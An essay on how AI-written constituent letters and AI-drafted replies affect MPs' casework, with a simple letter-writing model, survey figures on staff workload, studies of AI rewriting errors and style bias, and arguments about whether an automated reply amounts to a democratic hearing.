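A simple model shows how easier writing could change an MP's post. Suppose that 1,000 constituents have a view on some issue. Half write easily and need 20 minutes for a letter, while the other half struggle and need 50. Each person writes only if the issue is worth that much time to them, and in both groups the worth varies evenly from 0 to 60 minutes. If a letter takes *c* minutes, the number of letters from each group is

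500 × (60 − c) / 60

That gives 333 letters from the easy writers and 83 from the strugglers. If AI cuts everyone's time to 2 minutes, 483 people in each group write. If only the easy writers use AI, 483 of them write, along with 83 strugglers.

| Who uses AI | Letters from easy writers | Letters from strugglers | Average worth of the issue to those who write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 333 | 83 | 43 minutes |
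| Everyone | 483 | 483 | 31 minutes |
| Only easy writers | 483 | 83 | 35 minutes |

When everyone uses AI, people who struggle to write catch up completely with those who write easily. But the MP can then learn from the letters only what people think, and almost nothing about how strongly they feel. Before AI, the people who wrote thought the issue was worth 43 minutes on average, compared with 30 for all constituents. With AI, the average among those who write is 31. When only the people who write easily use AI, the MP still loses much of the information about how strongly people feel, and the gap between the groups widens from four letters to one to nearly six to one.

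The loss matters most when an office can't read every letter. Suppose it can properly read 417, the number it received before AI, and picks them at random from the new total of 967. It used to read letters from all 167 people who thought the issue worth at least 50 minutes, but now it reads letters from only 72 of them. The strugglers gain as a group, because the office reads 208 of their letters instead of 83. But it now reads letters from only 36 of the 83 strugglers who cared enough to write when it took them 50 minutes.

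Corpus and colleagues found no detectable change in the number of people writing petitions on Change.org, whereas the model predicts that the number of writers should more than double. One reason may be that people who open a petition form have already decided to write. Free chatbots were also already available, so the tool saved some users little time.

Other evidence supports the model better. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study which found that an app for requesting city services in Boston increased reports by 33%. They expect the largest surges where a successful request is worth money and the process used to be difficult, as with court claims and tax returns. Petitions usually don't fit that description, but much of what people ask MPs for does, such as help with benefits or a visa.

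### Twice as much email

MPs' offices in Britain report something close to the flood of messages in the model. PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* describes the 2026 survey of their staff, which drew a record 627 responses. Of those who responded, 64% had difficulty meeting the demands of the job in the time expected, and just over half were suffering psychological distress because of their work. Davey adds that staff estimated they were getting twice as much email as the year before, when fewer than half had been struggling.

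The doubling is an estimate, and staff under the most strain may have been the most likely to respond. Lilly notes in *Casework Crisis* that no public body collects figures on MPs' correspondence. One caseworker, Hollie Wickens, told Lilly that an office might expect about 1,000 emails a month when she started in the late 2010s, and that her current office can receive twice that. That is also a doubling, but over several years.

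AI is clearly part of the cause. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026) reports that about half the emails to Wickens's office now involve it in some way. But the growth began much earlier. The MP Ben Lake opened about 40 new cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150, and he told Lilly that "Covid changed everything". Estelle Warhurst, who has worked for MPs for more than 20 years, blames cuts to advice centres, which used to help people with the same problems. Even before chatbots, people could send one-click campaign emails in less than a minute.

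AI also makes letters longer. An association of British local government lawyers says that most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and that one ran to about 200 pages. A limit on the number of letters would not shorten them, and some public bodies have introduced word limits or fixed forms instead.

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in requests to government. They warn that their method can't show how much AI contributed. In 14 of the cases, governments responded by making it harder to submit requests, for example by blocking some senders or considering a fee. These measures are quick and usually work, but they tend to deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

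In the letter model, the effect of a hurdle depends on whether it is equally hard for both groups. If every letter took an extra 30 minutes of form-filling, 233 people in each group would write, and they would think the issue worth 46 minutes on average. The groups would have equal access to the MP, and a letter would be a better sign that its writer cared than it was before AI. But if the form took people who write easily 18 minutes and people who struggle to write 48, the numbers would return to their pre-AI levels of 333 and 83. Real hurdles are nearly always harder for disadvantaged people, since a fee is a greater burden on a poor constituent and an appointment on a shift worker.

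In *The end to governing in prose*, Loosemore (2026) argues that it was often wrong to treat effort as a sign of need, because people in the worst trouble may be the least able to write. He would rather the state used what it already knows to offer people what they are entitled to, and let them correct any mistakes. That would spare MPs many letters, since much of their casework comes from services that have failed somebody, but it would not help with letters about how an MP should vote.

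### When software writes both sides of the correspondence

MPs' offices could also use AI to answer the large volume of messages. Davey considers raising staffing budgets, but these have already risen by more than 68% since 2018, and a further increase would be unpopular with voters. Davey also considers clearer rules about which letters come first, but when Davey's office warned people that replies to mass campaigns would take longer, many still thought the wait was too long. The remaining option is to let AI answer campaign emails, which already get a standard reply.

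The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* says two experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch (2023) show that generative AI can raise constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. But Schilke and Reimann's experiments showed that people often trust a sender less when they learn that AI helped with the message, so the gain may depend on constituents not knowing that AI was used.

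Some objections are practical. PoliticsHome quotes the Labour MP Charlotte Nichols, who calls AI casework a "GDPR minefield", meaning that staff could break data protection law by pasting someone's medical or immigration history into an AI tool. She thinks MPs need twice as many staff and an honest conversation about how much correspondence people can expect them to handle.

MPs who don't write the replies may also think less about the issues. Lizzi Collinge, another Labour MP, told Lilly that answering policy questions individually takes time but is often a helpful way to think an issue through. An MP who has to tell a farmer why he supports a tax on farms may discover that he can't. If a chatbot produces a plausible answer, he won't find out until someone asks him in person. MPs who write their own replies don't always get credit for it, because some constituents assume that a letter written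 specially for them is a standard one.

If the constituent uses AI too, the exchange becomes rather absurd. Her chatbot expands three sentences about her damp flat into two pages. The office's software cuts these back to three sentences for a caseworker, then expands the caseworker's note into a page of sympathy, which the constituent may ask her chatbot to summarise. She could have sent the original three sentences, and offices could save everyone trouble by saying they are happy to receive short, plain notes.

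Each rewriting can also change the facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told language models to rewrite consumer complaints in different styles and keep every fact. Two AI checkers compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One found a change that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%. If the constituent's chatbot and the office's summary each carried that risk, the chance of at least one such change would be between 6% and 22%. The sampled rewrites came from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But a caseworker who reads only the summary would not notice the mistakes that remain.

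Priest mainly tested whether AI systems that decide on complaints favour some writing styles. Three systems gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-status style. On complaints held out of the initial analysis, the gaps between styles in how often the systems awarded money never exceeded half a percentage point, and the systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style. An office that used AI to sort its post would therefore probably not favour the well educated much, and might favour them less than a tired caseworker would. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, which is a good reason not to let software alone decide whose letter is urgent.

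Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, found that ChatGPT improved the writing in loan applications but made it harder for lenders to learn about borrowers from how they wrote. Lenders who adapted relied more on hard information. MPs' offices can likewise give weight to dates, documents and conversations rather than how moving a letter is. Meetings would be especially valuable, because a constituent can't delegate one to a chatbot. Yet Warhurst says some MPs have stopped holding face-to-face surgeries, their advice sessions for constituents, to save time.

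### Whether a summary counts as a hearing

Automation doesn't affect the value of some of an MP's work. If the MP's office gets a landlord to fix the damp, it hardly matters who drafted the emails. It is harder to say whether this matters when a constituent writes to change the MP's mind.

Deliberative democrats can object that citizens who write to officials are owed a human hearing. Representatives can't properly justify their decisions to people, as Gutmann and Thompson ask, without listening to their replies. A woman who writes that she will lose her job if the council cuts her bus route is asking someone with influence over the decision to take that into account. If software files her letter under "transport, against" and sends a warm reply, nobody has considered her situation.

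Defenders of AI replies can answer that citizens whose letters go unread aren't heard either. Nichols estimates that she can have 400 unanswered emails at any one time. Even before the volume of mail surged, a junior aide often skimmed the letter and chose a standard reply.

They are right about the old system, but that only justifies using AI in ways that bring more letters to a person's attention. An office can use it to find the suicidal constituent among 500 emails, group the campaign messages and list arguments the MP hasn't met before. A fluent automatic reply to a personal letter closes the case without bringing the letter to anyone's attention, and leaves the constituent believing somebody listened. A constituent who hears nothing at least knows that she should phone or try again.

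An MP could also read a random sample himself. If he received 500 emails a week and read 20 in full, at two minutes each, he would spend 40 minutes a week on them. Any one email would have only a 4% chance of reaching him, but in a year he would read about 1,000. That would be enough to estimate the share of emails on any topic to within about three percentage points, and to come across the reasons that a summary leaves out. His office could then truthfully tell people that staff read every request for help and that the MP reads some of the other emails himself.
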